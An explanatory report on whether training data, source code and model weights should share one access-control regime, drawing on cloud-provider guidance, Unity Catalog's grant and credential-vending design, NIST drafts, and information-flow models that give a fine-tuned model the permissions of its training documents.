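# Protecting training data, source code and model weights under one access-control regime

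## The three assets and how a platform controls access to them

Organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) models work with three kinds of asset: the training data, the source code that runs the training, and the weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. They commonly keep all three on one cloud platform or company cluster, often under the same accounts. Access control is the branch of computer security that determines who may read, change, copy or run each asset. An organisation has a shared regime when a single set of identities, permissions, enforcement points and logs covers all three.

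Specialists disagree about how far the three assets should share access controls. Much of the disagreement comes from the weights. A storage system handles them like any other files, but they can contain recoverable pieces of their training data, and in some formats opening a model file runs code.

### What the three assets are

Training data are the examples a model learns from, such as text, images, audio, sensor readings and customer records. According to Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, raw data can come in massive volumes and several formats, so large datasets may need to be stored across many machines. Engineers then clean the data by removing duplicates, wrong labels and details such as card numbers, and by converting units. They sometimes add artificial examples. Each pass produces another dataset, and Google recommends recording its lineage, meaning the sources and transformations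 that went into it.

Source code comes in layers. Frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX do the heavy computation, and most teams download them rather than write their own. On top sits the organisation's model code, which fixes the architecture: how many layers of computation the model has, and of what type. The scripts that prepare data and steer the training belong here too. So, for practical purposes, do the hyperparameters, settings that people choose before a run starts, which appear as an asset in their own right in OWASP's *General controls*. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance.)

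The weights are numbers that determine how strongly each feature of an input counts towards the output. Training starts from random values, or for large models more often from an existing pretrained model, and adjusts the weights until the predictions come close to the right answers. The weights take up much less space than the training data. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A trained model consists of the weights and the code that runs them. Nobody can check the weights by reading them, because there are too many and the numbers are not meaningful to a human reader.

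Weights therefore derive from data and code, but some training data also derives from existing models. Engineers use one model to generate examples for another, and people's ratings of a model's answers become a dataset for its next round of training.

| | Training data | Source code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Usually the largest; big sets need distributed storage | Small, often megabytes | In between: about 140 gigabytes for 70 billion weights |
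| Who needs it | Data engineers and the training job; some application engineers, to read only | Most engineers; the training job; the serving system, in part | The training job, evaluators and the serving system; few people need the file itself |
| How often it changes | With each new source or round of cleaning; continuously in some systems | Daily, by many hands | Constantly during a run, then hardly at all once a version is final |
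| What a thief gains | Personal data, company secrets | The methods for preparing data and training | A finished model, and a private copy on which to rehearse attacks |
| What a tamperer can do | Corrupt every model that later learns from the set | Make a training job leak files or alter data | Change one model's behaviour directly, or swap the file |
| What it derives from | Outside sources and users; sometimes other models | Programmers' work and outside libraries | Training data and source code, often earlier weights as well |

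OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of its guide to AI security, describes two harms from the theft of model weights. A competitor gets the intellectual property, and an attacker gets a copy to search for inputs that defeat the original, without monitoring or query limits. Leaked code reveals how an organisation works, but a thief who has only the code still needs the data and a lot of computing power.

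Tampering deserves as much attention as theft. OWASP calls it poisoning and gives the example of an attacker who breaks into a training database and adds pictures of houses labeled "fighter planes", so that an autonomous missile attacks houses. A good test set may expose this. But if the attacker uses only houses with white crosses on the door, the tests are likely to pass because no test picture shows such a house, and the hidden rule does not appear in any code that a reviewer could read. An intruder who can write to the stored weights can get a similar effect without touching the data, but changing the data can affect more models. Google warns that one leaked credential that allows changes to a dataset could affect every model trained on it. Permission to read a dataset should therefore not include permission to change it.

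### How a platform decides who may do what

In every request on a platform, somebody or something asks to perform an operation on an object. The *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies, calls the requester the subject, while cloud companies use the term principal. A principal can be a person, a group, a program or an AI agent. Google Cloud's *IAM principals* lists accounts for humans and accounts for machine workloads as distinct types. A permission is the right to perform one operation, such as reading or deleting, on an object or a class of objects.

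The platform must authenticate a principal, by verifying the identity it presents, before checking any permissions. It then makes the authorisation decision, which is whether to permit or refuse the request. *Access Controls*, part of RAND's guide to AI security, repeats OWASP's advice to refuse access by default and check permissions on every request.

The simplest way to record permissions is an access control list (ACL), which lists the principals allowed to use a given file or object. Each object needs its own list, and its owner has to decide who goes on it. NIST observes that users accumulate privileges when owners fail to remove names. Role-based access control attaches permissions to a role, such as data engineer, and then assigns people to roles, so permissions can be managed centrally. It works poorly when access depends on several conditions at once, such as a person's job, location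 and recent training, because administrators end up creating a role for each combination, a problem practitioners call "role explosion".

Attribute-based access control grants or denies access using rules about properties of the principal, the object and the circumstances. In NIST's hospital example, all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the medical records of heart patients. Nobody has to list the nurses, and a new nurse gets access on arrival. On an AI platform, a comparable rule might let members of a project read any dataset, repository or model that carries the project's label. This is appealing because one rule can cover all three types of asset, but someone must keep the labels accurate.

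Under any of these methods, the standard advice is least privilege, which means giving a principal only the permissions its task needs. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* warns that predefined roles often contain more permissions than people need. The broadest of them, the administrator role for the company's AI platform, lets its holder export datasets and models, start training jobs and deploy the results. An administrator can also write a custom role with a single permission, to request predictions from one endpoint (an address at which a model answers). A program with that role can use the model but cannot control the endpoint.

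Programs need identities, just as people do. A service account is an identity for a program, such as a training job. According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, a program that signs in as a service account can access everything that account is allowed to reach, regardless of what the program needs at that moment.

Datasets and saved weights usually sit in storage buckets, which are named containers for files in a cloud. Code sits in a repository, which keeps past versions and a record of who changed what. Finished models go into a model registry, which Google calls a model hub. It holds the versions of each model and records which of them may go into service. Encryption at rest scrambles stored files so that a stolen disk is useless without the key. It doesn't stop a principal with read permission, because the platform decrypts the file on request. Audit logs record which identity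 did what, and when. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* call for encryption of stored data and for backups that nobody can alter, especially backups of logs, since an intruder who can edit a log can erase the traces of a break-in.

### One training run, step by step

Suppose an engineer wants to train a model on customer records. After signing in, the engineer at first acts under a personal identity, which has the access the company has granted to that person or their roles: a code repository, perhaps a sample of the data, and the right to submit jobs. RAND would let only authorised roles submit jobs that start or change a training run.

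When an engineer submits a job on SageMaker AI, Amazon's service for training and running models, the request names an execution role, a set of permissions that the service takes on for the job. The engineer needs a separate permission to pass that role to the service. According to AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*, the job then uses the role, rather than the engineer's own identity, to reach the input data in storage. Because the engineer writes the code that the job runs, permission to submit a job under a role lets the engineer use code to do anything the role allows, including reading data that the engineer could not open directly.

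How much this matters depends on how carefully someone set up the role. AWS offers a ready-made policy whose permissions it calls "fairly broad". The policy lets a job list every bucket in the account, and read, write and delete any file if "sagemaker" appears in the name of the file or its bucket. AWS's sample code saves a job's results in a folder called "sagemaker" in a default bucket. If two teams in one account both follow the sample, each team's jobs would probably have access to the other's data and weights, because the policy grants access based on names, regardless of how sensitive the files are. AWS also supplies a template that limits the same operations to buckets the administrator specifies.

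Google's equivalent, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, by default runs training code under a service agent that belongs to the whole project, so jobs share an identity. An engineer can instead attach a different service account to each job, which lets many users launch jobs in one project while each user's jobs can access only a particular table or bucket. Google allows at most 20 such accounts per project, region and service, so a busy project cannot give every job its own.

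When the job reads its data, a well-configured account gives it access to only one dataset. Google's primer treats this restriction as essential because code with excessive access could silently alter the data that other models will learn from, and such poisoning is extremely hard to detect. Engineers keep the data close to the processors during training for speed, which creates more data movement to protect.

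On Google Cloud, the code is packaged with its libraries in a container image, which the platform's default service account pulls from storage. Administrators cannot choose a different account for this step. The job then runs under a separate account, and everything in the image, including third-party libraries, can use that account's permissions.

As it runs, the training job saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which training can resume after a hardware failure. It saves them under the same account that read the data, so that account also needs write permission. One account can then access the data, the code and the partly trained weights. Google describes how an attacker could exploit this by changing the model code. Training across many machines legitimately requires operations that send data over a network. An attacker could combine these with operations that read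 files to steal training data, stored credentials or anything else the job can open.

At the end of the run, the engineer or an automated pipeline under a service account selects a checkpoint, usually the latest, and moves it to the registry, often in a format that bundles weights and architecture. Google Cloud has separate permissions for uploading a model and creating a training job, so a company can give them to different principals. Checkpoints are meant to be temporary, but any that remain in the bucket are worth nearly as much to a thief as the registered model, and the registry's controls do not apply to them.

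Finally, a serving system loads the model under another account. Google Cloud's default serving account can read the model's files, and the company tells developers not to rely on it for anything more. The customer-facing application needs only permission to request predictions and never accesses the weights. In batch inference, however, where a model processes a stored set of inputs, the platform's general service agent still handles the storage, even if an administrator has attached a narrower account.

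On Google Cloud, a single run involves at least four identities: the engineer's, the one that pulls the image, the job's and the serving system's. A log of reads from the data bucket would show the job's account, which an investigator would have to match with the record of who submitted the job. That may be impossible if several people's jobs share an account. In a draft outline of security controls for predictive AI, NIST (2026) suggests giving each training pipeline, inference service and monitoring agent its own identity, and restricting each service account to specific datasets, model artifacts and computing resources. Organisations are not required to follow these suggestions. The outline is part of a wider NIST project, named *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* in October 2026, which lists training and test data, model weights and configuration settings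 among the components to protect.

### Why AI development differs from ordinary software development

An AI model has to learn from real data, so that data is in the development environment, where engineers experiment. In ordinary software, programmers typically build and test with invented records, and sensitive data stays in production, where customers use the finished system. OWASP lists this difference first among seven particularities of AI development. Under ISO 27002, an international standard for security controls, organisations should separate development, testing and production. OWASP considers this only a partial solution and recommends further divisions inside the development environment, because some developers never process data.

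By contrast, the entry on data exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data) in NIST's draft concentrates on the deployed model. It assumes that exfiltration may have less impact during development and training, where conventional IT methods may prevent it. That might be adequate for the first of NIST's two use cases, predicting equipment failures from sensor readings. For the second, screening job applicants' CVs, OWASP's reasoning looks stronger because a training set of CVs is sensitive from the day it arrives.

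Outside components also directly affect access control. In AI work, data-processing libraries and the training framework run in the development environment, beside the training data and the weights. A malicious version of such a library could read the data, copy the weights or poison either without a stolen password, because the job's service account already has access to both. The supply chain is also longer than in ordinary software, because organisations obtain datasets, whole models, model hosting and ready-made abilities for AI agents from other parties, as well as code.

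OWASP also notes that source code, configuration and weights are typically critical intellectual property, and that an attacker can manipulate a model's behaviour through any of them or through the data. It adds that some development involves more than one organisation. In federated learning, for instance, several parties train one model without pooling their data. This can reduce the risk that all the data leak at once, but each additional participant gives an attacker another place from which to poison the result.

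OWASP recommends that organisations add training data, model parameters and technical documentation to their existing security management system, which favours a common regime. It also recommends storing these assets in separate areas, open only to people who work with them directly, and, where the hardware allows, hiding data and weights even from the engineers who train the model. These recommendations are compatible because one system can govern many areas. How many areas to create and how strictly to separate them remain open questions.

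There are four views on whether one access-control regime should protect all three assets. Some specialists want one regime for everything, and others want each model to have the same access permissions as its training data. A third view is that the weights should be isolated more strictly, and a fourth is that code and know-how should be divided so that no one has all of it. The choice depends on four questions: how much training data an attacker can recover from weights, whether a model file is data or a program, whether a breach exposes more when models are stored with other assets, and how much separate protection costs and whether it works.

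## The case for one regime over all three assets

Most organisations have a security system before they train their first model: a list of assets to protect, a staff directory, rules for granting access, and logs. Supporters of a shared regime want to bring training data, source code and weights under that system instead of building a separate one for AI.

OWASP advises organisations to add data, model parameters and documentation to their existing security management system. It argues that ISO 27001, the international standard for such systems, can protect development environments even though it does not deal with them explicitly, as long as the organisation lists the relevant assets and the threats to them. The organisation can then apply familiar measures such as encryption, least privilege, staff screening and monitoring for suspicious changes outside office hours. RAND has also found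 that the basic controls for weights and for know-how overlap.

The risk of tampering is another reason for common rules. A model needs more than its weights to run, including configuration files, code and, for a language model, a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. OWASP warns that a change to any required file can introduce malicious behaviour or make the model worse, so an integrity check has to cover them all. That is harder when separate systems hold the weights and the code, each with its own record of approved versions.

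### Side doors between separate systems

Many companies store tables as files in cloud storage and use a catalogue, a service that records each table's name, columns and location. *Unity Catalog* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in Hive Metastore, which it calls arguably the most widely used catalogue of its type. A program looks up a table's location in Hive Metastore and then fetches the files from storage, where the cloud provider's own rules govern access. The rules for a table can therefore disagree with the rules for its files. If an administrator removes an analyst's access to a table but forgets to remove access to the storage bucket, the analyst can still read the data by giving the file path.

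A model registry that does not control its own storage has the same weakness, because a user whose download it refuses may still be able to copy the model directly from the storage bucket. The registry would not log that copy. An investigator would have to find it in the storage log, which might give only a path and an account name.

Chandra and colleagues work for Databricks, which sells a product meant to solve this problem, so their criticism of other catalogues deserves some caution. But they also report that customers open most tables only by name and about 7% by storage path as well. If that share holds across the 100 million tables in the system, customers regularly open about seven million tables both ways.

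### How Unity Catalog controls access

Databricks has run Unity Catalog since 2021 and open-sourced its core in 2024. The catalog applies the same permissions whether a program requests an asset by name or by path.

Every asset has a three-part name. In `retail.records.purchases`, `retail` is a catalog, `records` is a schema and `purchases` is a table. (Databricks also uses "catalog" in the name of the whole system.) A catalog typically matches a department or a stage of work, such as development or production, and a schema matches a project. A schema can also hold models, functions and volumes (folders for files such as images and text). All the catalogs in a region normally belong to one metastore, which stores their names and permissions.

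Administrators assign permissions through grants modelled on SQL, the standard database language. To read the purchases table, an analyst needs SELECT on the table, USE SCHEMA on `records` and USE CATALOG on `retail`. Whoever runs a catalog or schema can withhold its USE permission to keep others out, even those with grants on the objects inside it. The USE permissions alone give no access to data.

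Whoever creates an asset owns it, holds every permission on it and can grant those permissions to others. A schema's administrator can manage permissions on the tables inside it but must grant themselves access before reading them. Any such administrator can make that grant, so the requirement is more useful for leaving a record in the audit log than for preventing access.

Permissions also pass downwards, which is called permission inheritance. A SELECT grant on the catalog `retail` covers every table in it, including tables created later, so administrators don't have to repeat the grant for each new table.

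To connect names with files, Unity Catalog does not allow two assets in a metastore to have overlapping storage paths. Any path therefore leads to at most one asset and one set of permissions. Administrators give access to the storage itself only to the catalogue service. Users and programs have no standing credentials for the buckets and must ask the service for temporary ones, an arrangement known as credential vending:

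1. A program requests an asset by name or by storage path, and specifies whether it wants to read or write.
2. If the program gave a path, the service looks up the asset at that path.
3. The service checks the permissions of the user or program behind the request.
4. It issues a temporary credential that opens only that asset's files, and only for the requested type of access.
5. The program uses the credential to fetch the files directly from cloud storage.

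A credential lasts tens of minutes, and removing someone's permission does not cancel the credentials that person already has. Chandra and colleagues report that customers generally accept the delay. With model weights, however, the delay could leave enough time for theft. A thief with half an hour left on a credential could copy the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model at about 78 megabytes a second, an ordinary speed for a cloud server.

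An administrator can hide some of a table's rows or columns, for instance so that managers see salaries only for their own staff. A storage credential opens whole files, so the program that processes the data has to do the filtering, and Unity Catalog allows this only in programs that isolate users' code. Machine-learning jobs that need GPUs may lack that isolation, in which case they have to send their queries to a separate filtering service that returns only the permitted data. The same row-level rules can therefore apply to a training job and an analyst's query, though the training job may need the extra service.

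The service logs requests, permission decisions, and asset creation and deletion in the same way for every asset type. Because programs access the storage directly, the service's log can show that a job obtained a credential for a model, but only the cloud provider's storage log would show how many files the job then copied.

The system also keeps lineage, a record of which assets went into which others. A background service assembles this record from programs' reports of what they read and wrote, so it sometimes lags slightly and has gaps where a program reports nothing. Databricks' *What is Unity Catalog?* describes lineage that covers individual columns and includes the notebooks and jobs involved. According to Databricks' *Data governance with Unity Catalog*, lineage also covers the models that use the data, so an engineer who finds a poisoned table could look up which models were trained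 on it. Lineage does not change permissions by itself, so a model trained on a restricted table is not automatically restricted.

### How models became another type of asset

Databricks had to build little to add models to Unity Catalog. MLflow, an open-source machine learning toolkit, already had registered models with multiple versions, and Databricks' engineers defined these as a new asset type inside a schema. A short specification for each type sets out its place in the hierarchy, its operations and permissions, and its life cycle. Models inherited nearly everything else, including grants, credential vending and auditing, from the part of Unity Catalog that all asset types share. The engineers then wrote two MLflow modules, one to look up models in Unity Catalog and one to request temporary credentials and transfer the files.

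Unity Catalog is good evidence that a control system built for tables can govern weights with few changes. This works because Unity Catalog treats a model as a name attached to a folder of files, whatever the weights contain.

In 2025 about 9,000 customers used Unity Catalog to manage some 100 million tables, 550,000 volumes and 400,000 models. It handled about 60,000 calls a second. Tables outnumbered models by 250 to one, so most of the experience is with tables. In two standard database benchmarks, Chandra and colleagues found no statistical difference in speed between Unity Catalog and Hive Metastore, although only Unity Catalog was checking permissions and issuing credentials. They did not count breaches or excessive grants, so the case for better security rests on the design.

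Databricks has since added services to the same hierarchy, including AI agents and the tools they call. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) goes further, proposing a "governance control plane" that would cover data access, the inferences a system may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take.

### Letting a team use a model but not copy it

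Suppose a retailer wants to predict which customers will leave. A team writes the code, and the training job runs under its own service account, `churn_job`. An administrator could begin with five grants:

```
GRANT USE CATALOG ON CATALOG retail TO `churn_job`;
GRANT USE SCHEMA ON SCHEMA retail.records TO `churn_job`;
GRANT SELECT ON TABLE retail.records.purchases TO `churn_job`;
GRANT USE SCHEMA ON SCHEMA retail.models TO `churn_job`;
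GRANT CREATE MODEL ON SCHEMA retail.models TO `churn_job`;
```

These grants let the job read but not change one table, and register a model. The team now needs to use that model, and the obvious next grant is EXECUTE. According to the November 2026 version of Databricks' *Unity Catalog privileges reference*, EXECUTE on a registered model lets the holder both load it for inference and download its files. Unity Catalog therefore doesn't separate permission to use a registered model from permission to copy it.

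A program that loads a model from the registry runs it on its own machine, so it needs a copy of the weights there. Letting people use the model without copying it requires another party to hold the model and answer their requests.

Databricks offers this arrangement as a model service. *Discover and govern access to model services* explains that a request to the service runs with the privileges of the service's owner, so the caller needs no direct access to the models behind it. The administrator could put the service in a separate schema, `retail.services`, and give the team USE CATALOG on `retail`, USE SCHEMA on `retail.services` and EXECUTE on the service, but no permissions in `retail.models`. Databricks lists its own hosted models and outside providers' models as destinations for such a service, so the retailer should confirm that the service can also use a model the retailer trained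 itself. If it can't, an ordinary prediction endpoint would serve the same purpose, as does the Google Cloud role whose single permission lets a program only request predictions.

The team could still get the weights through the training job. The team writes the code that `churn_job` runs, and `churn_job` can download the model because it created the model and therefore owns it. Access would be tighter if a release account created the model's registry entry and the administrator replaced the job's CREATE MODEL permission with CREATE MODEL VERSION on that entry. The job could then add a version but not execute existing ones.

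Even then, the training job has the new weights in memory and needs permission to write checkpoints to a storage volume. The team must not be able to read that volume, and someone outside the team has to review the training code for instructions that send a copy of the weights elsewhere. Access grants alone cannot stop the team from copying the weights when it controls the training code.

### How far one broad grant reaches

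Now suppose the administrator tires of adding analysts to one model at a time, and writes:

```
GRANT EXECUTE ON SCHEMA retail.models TO `analysts`;
```

The schema contains two small forecasting models, and the analysts already have the USE permissions. Six months later, another team registers a language model fine-tuned on customers' complaint letters. The analysts can immediately download its weights. Nobody decided to give them this access, and the new team may not know about a grant made on the schema before their model existed.

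A grant made for another purpose can also cover models. Databricks classes registered models as a type of function, and EXECUTE on a schema covers all its current and future functions. If an administrator gave analysts EXECUTE on a schema so that they could run a currency converter, the grant also covers any model later stored there.

A grant of ALL PRIVILEGES can also expand without any change to the assets. The system determines which permissions the grant includes each time it checks a request, so when Databricks introduces a new type of permission, existing holders get it automatically. Databricks excludes four permissions, including one that lets outside programs obtain credentials for tables, to prevent accidental data leaks or privilege escalation. EXECUTE on models is not excluded, so someone with ALL PRIVILEGES on a catalog can download every model in it, provided they have access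 to the containers that hold the models.

Ready-made roles create similar risks. Atlan's software builds searchable inventories of data and needs only the descriptions of its customers' models. According to Atlan's *Permissions for Databricks AI models*, the READ METADATA permission is enough for this. Databricks' Data Reader preset would also work, but it adds EXECUTE and access to data, so a customer who chose it for convenience would let the inventory tool download the weights.

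By default, Databricks gives all users EXECUTE on `system.ai`, the schema that contains the models it hosts. To restrict access, an administrator has to remove this grant and then approve models individually. The platform enforces the change automatically for some ways of running a model, but Databricks tells administrators to delete by hand any disallowed endpoints with reserved capacity. A change in the central catalogue therefore does not always stop a model already in service.

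The remedy is to grant access more narrowly, and Databricks recommends granting EXECUTE on individual functions. For companies with too many models to grant individually, Databricks' *ABAC GRANT policies* describes a rule that gives EXECUTE only on models with the tag `lifecycle = 'production'`. Under this rule, the analysts could not use the model trained on complaint letters until someone tagged it. Anyone who can apply the tag can then release a model, and Databricks requires a separate permission to apply centrally governed tags.

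Permission inheritance is both a major attraction of a shared regime and one of its main dangers. It saves the most work when the assets in a container are alike, as tables in one project often are. Models in the same schema can differ much more in sensitivity, depending on their training data.

### How much source code is covered

Unity Catalog falls furthest short of a regime for all three assets in its coverage of source code. It controls functions, which are saved pieces of logic, and its volumes can hold code files. But Databricks does not let administrators use it to grant permissions on repositories or on notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write and run code. Notebooks belong to a team's workspace, though they do appear in the catalogue's lineage record. Companies usually keep their main training code in a separate repository service with its own permissions and logs.

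A shared staff directory can connect the two systems. Databricks supports connectors for Okta and Microsoft Entra ID, two widely used identity services. If the repository uses the same directory, removing a departing engineer from it can end their access to code, data and weights.

Lineage also connects the assets. Each model version carries the identifier of the MLflow run that produced it. If the team recorded the code version used in that run, an investigator can trace the weights back to the repository.

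Unity Catalog can also restrict which code runs near the data. On clusters that several users share, start-up scripts and certain libraries can run only if they are on an allowlist. The list is empty by default, and Databricks recommends letting only trusted administrators change it.

A company with this setup uses the same identities for all three assets, but only data and weights share permissions, enforcement points and logs. A review of the grants in Unity Catalog would not show who can change the training script and thereby change what the job does with the data. Protecting the code is therefore part of protecting the other two assets, even if a different system does it.

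### How NIST extends its general controls to AI

NIST similarly adapts existing security controls to AI. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a general list of security and privacy controls, written for US federal agencies and used more widely. An overlay adapts a selection of those controls to a particular situation. For AI, NIST starts from a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and matches each attack to existing controls. It then identifies which controls an organisation should already have under the baseline for moderate-impact systems, and tailors the selected controls to AI.

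NIST assumes that the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme, and its draft entry on least privilege allows AI access control to be part of the organisation-wide identity system. For each of the eleven sample controls in its January 2026 outline, NIST proposes to add explanatory guidance on AI but leaves the wording of the requirement unchanged. For one, vulnerability scanning, it also proposes to set a parameter. This supports the view that existing rules largely suffice, though the sample is small and concerns only predictive AI. The volume for developers of AI models, which matters more for protecting valuable weights, is still to come. NIST's list of further candidate controls includes system partitioning and process isolation, so a common set of rules can still require separation.

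The work is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026, and planned to complete the whole series in 2027. In early December 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed that outline as the latest document. The new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and does not indicate a change of subject. NIST is also revising its attack taxonomy. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a new draft that focuses on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December.

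A more general companion document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a set of desired security outcomes, to AI. It covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and the use of AI in defence. NIST published the preliminary draft in December 2025, took comments until the end of January and held three working sessions in April and May 2026. It had planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but in mid-November its *Cyber SI Profile* still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". An organisation that wants to extend its existing controls to AI therefore has only drafts from NIST to work with.

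### Is a central catalogue a single point of failure?

Critics of a central catalogue can point to two dangers: an outage could stop all work, and a break-in could expose every asset.

Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that Unity Catalog's availability determines that of everything that depends on it. Their design reduces the effects of an outage because data do not pass through the catalogue, so programs that already have credentials can keep reading and writing until the credentials expire. That would protect a short query, but a training run that lasts for days needs new credentials repeatedly. Databricks also spreads metastores across several servers, and the system does not depend on each metastore having only one server in charge of it. An outage is still a risk, but a familiar one, since companies already depend on central sign-in services.

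The risk of a break-in is harder to answer, because the catalogue service holds the credentials for all the storage it manages. An intruder who controls it could reach the data and the weights together. Supporters can reply that the alternative is to distribute long-lasting storage credentials among people, jobs and tools, and that stealing any one of them could give access to a whole bucket. Shared service accounts can make that risk worse. With credential vending, a stolen credential gives access to one asset for about an hour at most. The company accepts the risk of a rare but very large failure in return for making common failures smaller, and it can concentrate its defences on one service.

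A company can also separate the assets within one regime. In Databricks, assets in one metastore are inaccessible from another by default. Databricks recommends a separate storage location for each catalog, and administrators can restrict a catalog and its storage credentials to particular workspaces. A company could give its weights their own catalog, bucket and workspace while using the same groups and audit log as for everything else. An engineer's stolen password would then be less likely to expose all three assets.

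These divisions offer little protection against an intruder who controls the catalogue service, or an administrator with authority over the whole metastore. In the commercial version, Databricks runs the service in its own cloud account, so customers must also trust the company's staff and defences. Customers can run the open-source version themselves, but it lacks some features. This risk seems worth accepting for a retailer with a model that predicts which customers will leave, because a careless grant or a forgotten storage bucket is more likely to cause a loss than a takeover of the catalogue service. A developer whose weights attract the most capable attackers has more reason to worry about a takeover.

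## The case for giving a model the permissions of its training data

In the retailer's catalogue, one grant on a schema let analysts download a model fine-tuned on customers' complaint letters, even if they weren't allowed to read the letters. Some security researchers would call that a breach of the letters' permissions, because they regard a model as a derivative of its training data, much like a copy or a summary. An organisation should therefore base access to a model on the permissions on its training data, instead of leaving the decision to whoever runs the schema.

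### Labels that follow information

The reasoning goes back to research on military computers in the 1970s. An access control list protects a file but not copies of its contents. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) illustrates this with three users. Tom lets Dick read a confidential file but keeps Harry out. Dick copies the file and, as owner of the copy, can let Harry read it. Even if Dick is loyal, a text editor supplied by Harry could secretly make the copy while Dick works. A training job resembles that text editor because it reads files under access lists that their owners chose, then writes a new file, the weights, under a list that someone else chose.

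*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) proposed controlling where information may flow as well as who may open a file. Every object has a security class, and a flow relation defines which classes may receive information from which others. When a program combines information from two objects, the result belongs to the least upper bound of their classes, which is the least restrictive class at least as strict as both. The classes form a lattice if every pair has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. In Denning's example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. Anything that combines medical and financial information carries both labels and may flow only into objects that also carry both.

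The Bell-LaPadula model enforces such a policy with two rules. The simple-security property allows a program to read an object only if the program's label is at least as strict as the object's. The star-property allows it to write to an object only if the object's label is at least as strict as the program's. A training job that reads secret records must therefore run at the secret level and can save its weights only in storage that is secret or stricter. The system assumes that any information that could have passed into the output did, so nobody has to work out what the job did with the records.

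Most companies use lists of names rather than levels of secrecy. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, translate the theory by making each document's label the set of users who may read it. A smaller set is stricter, so combining documents means keeping only the users that all the sets have in common. For a model M trained on documents d₁ to dₙ, with ℓ standing for the set of authorised users:

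ℓ(M) = ℓ(d₁) ∩ ℓ(d₂) ∩ … ∩ ℓ(dₙ)

Opening the model to people who lack access to its training data is a declassification, a deliberate release of information to more people. A company may decide to do that, but an administrator who shares a model without checking the data makes the decision unknowingly.

The guarantee that Wutschitz and colleagues want is non-interference. Take two datasets, D and D′, that contain the same documents as far as a group of users U can see, and differ only in documents that the group cannot read. A system f satisfies non-interference if, for every question x and every set of possible answers S:

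Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S]

The hidden documents then do not affect the answers or their probabilities, so no series of questions can reveal anything about those documents.

### Microsoft's rule for fine-tuned models

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this thinking to companies that fine-tune language models on internal documents. Their security requirement is that access to a fine-tuned model must not give users any information they are not authorised to have. To meet it, they propose that a company provide the model only to users who are authorised to access every document used in the fine-tuning.

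The rule that a model takes on the permissions of its training data is strict because the usual defences only make leaks less likely. A filter on a model's answers can catch card numbers, but it cannot determine whether an answer about pay comes from a policy that the person asking is not allowed to read. The model might also paraphrase the policy without repeating a sentence of it.

The drawback is that a company that trains a model on all its documents may have nobody authorised to use it. Bhatt and colleagues therefore choose the documents and the users together. They treat the access lists as a bipartite graph, with documents on one side and users, or groups of users, on the other. Lines run only between the two sides, and connect a user to a document wherever a list permits access. A biclique is a set of users and documents in which every user is connected to every document. They prove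 that a company can fine-tune a model on the documents in any biclique and give it to the users in that biclique without violating the principle, because each of those users may read each of those documents.

An administrator who already knows who will use the model can scan the lists once and keep every document open to all of those people. Without a preference, the natural target is the maximum biclique, which has the most lines and so the largest product of users and documents. Finding it is NP-complete, and no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut:

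1. Take each distinct access list in the collection as a candidate group of users.
2. Collect every document that is open to the whole group.
3. Add any other user who can read all of those documents.
4. Discard the candidate if it has too few users or documents.
5. Among the rest, choose the one with the highest product of users and documents.

Suppose a company has four users, A, B, C and D, and five documents. All four can read d1. A, B and C can read d2 and d3, A and B can read d4, and only D can read d5. If the company trains on everything, d5 excludes A, B and C while d4 excludes D, so nobody may use the model. The shortcut produces four candidates:

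| Access list tried | Documents open to the whole group | Users who can read them all | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | d1 | A, B, C, D | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| A, B, C | d1, d2, d3 | A, B, C | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| A, B | d1, d2, d3, d4 | A, B | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| D | d1, d5 | D | 1 × 2 = 2 |

The company would train on d1, d2 and d3 and give the model to A, B and C.

The shortcut always finds the maximum if one of the access lists contains exactly the users in that maximum. Bhatt and colleagues expect this to be common in companies where a few groups govern access to most documents. Elsewhere, the shortcut can fail badly. For example, if 100 personnel files are each open to two HR officers and the employee concerned, the best choice is the two officers with all 100 files, which scores 200. But the three people on each list share only one file, so the shortcut never scores more than 3. Adding a single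 memo open only to the two officers would let it find the whole set. Such failures make the model less useful but no less secure, because every candidate is still a biclique.

Microsoft offers an initial version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product with which large customers fine-tune models on their own documents.

### Who and what the rule leaves out

In the worked example, user D gets no model, and d4 and d5 go unused. Bhatt and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between covering users and covering documents. A model for the whole company can learn only from documents that everyone may read, which probably excludes much of the specialised knowledge that made fine-tuning attractive. Training a separate model for each user would avoid this problem but would be prohibitively expensive.

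The product of users and documents is also a crude measure of value. If d4 is the manual that the model most needs, choosing users A and B with four documents is better than choosing A, B and C with three, despite the lower score. Where an access list names groups, a department of 5,000 people counts the same as one person. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving more weight to important users or documents, but leave this for future work.

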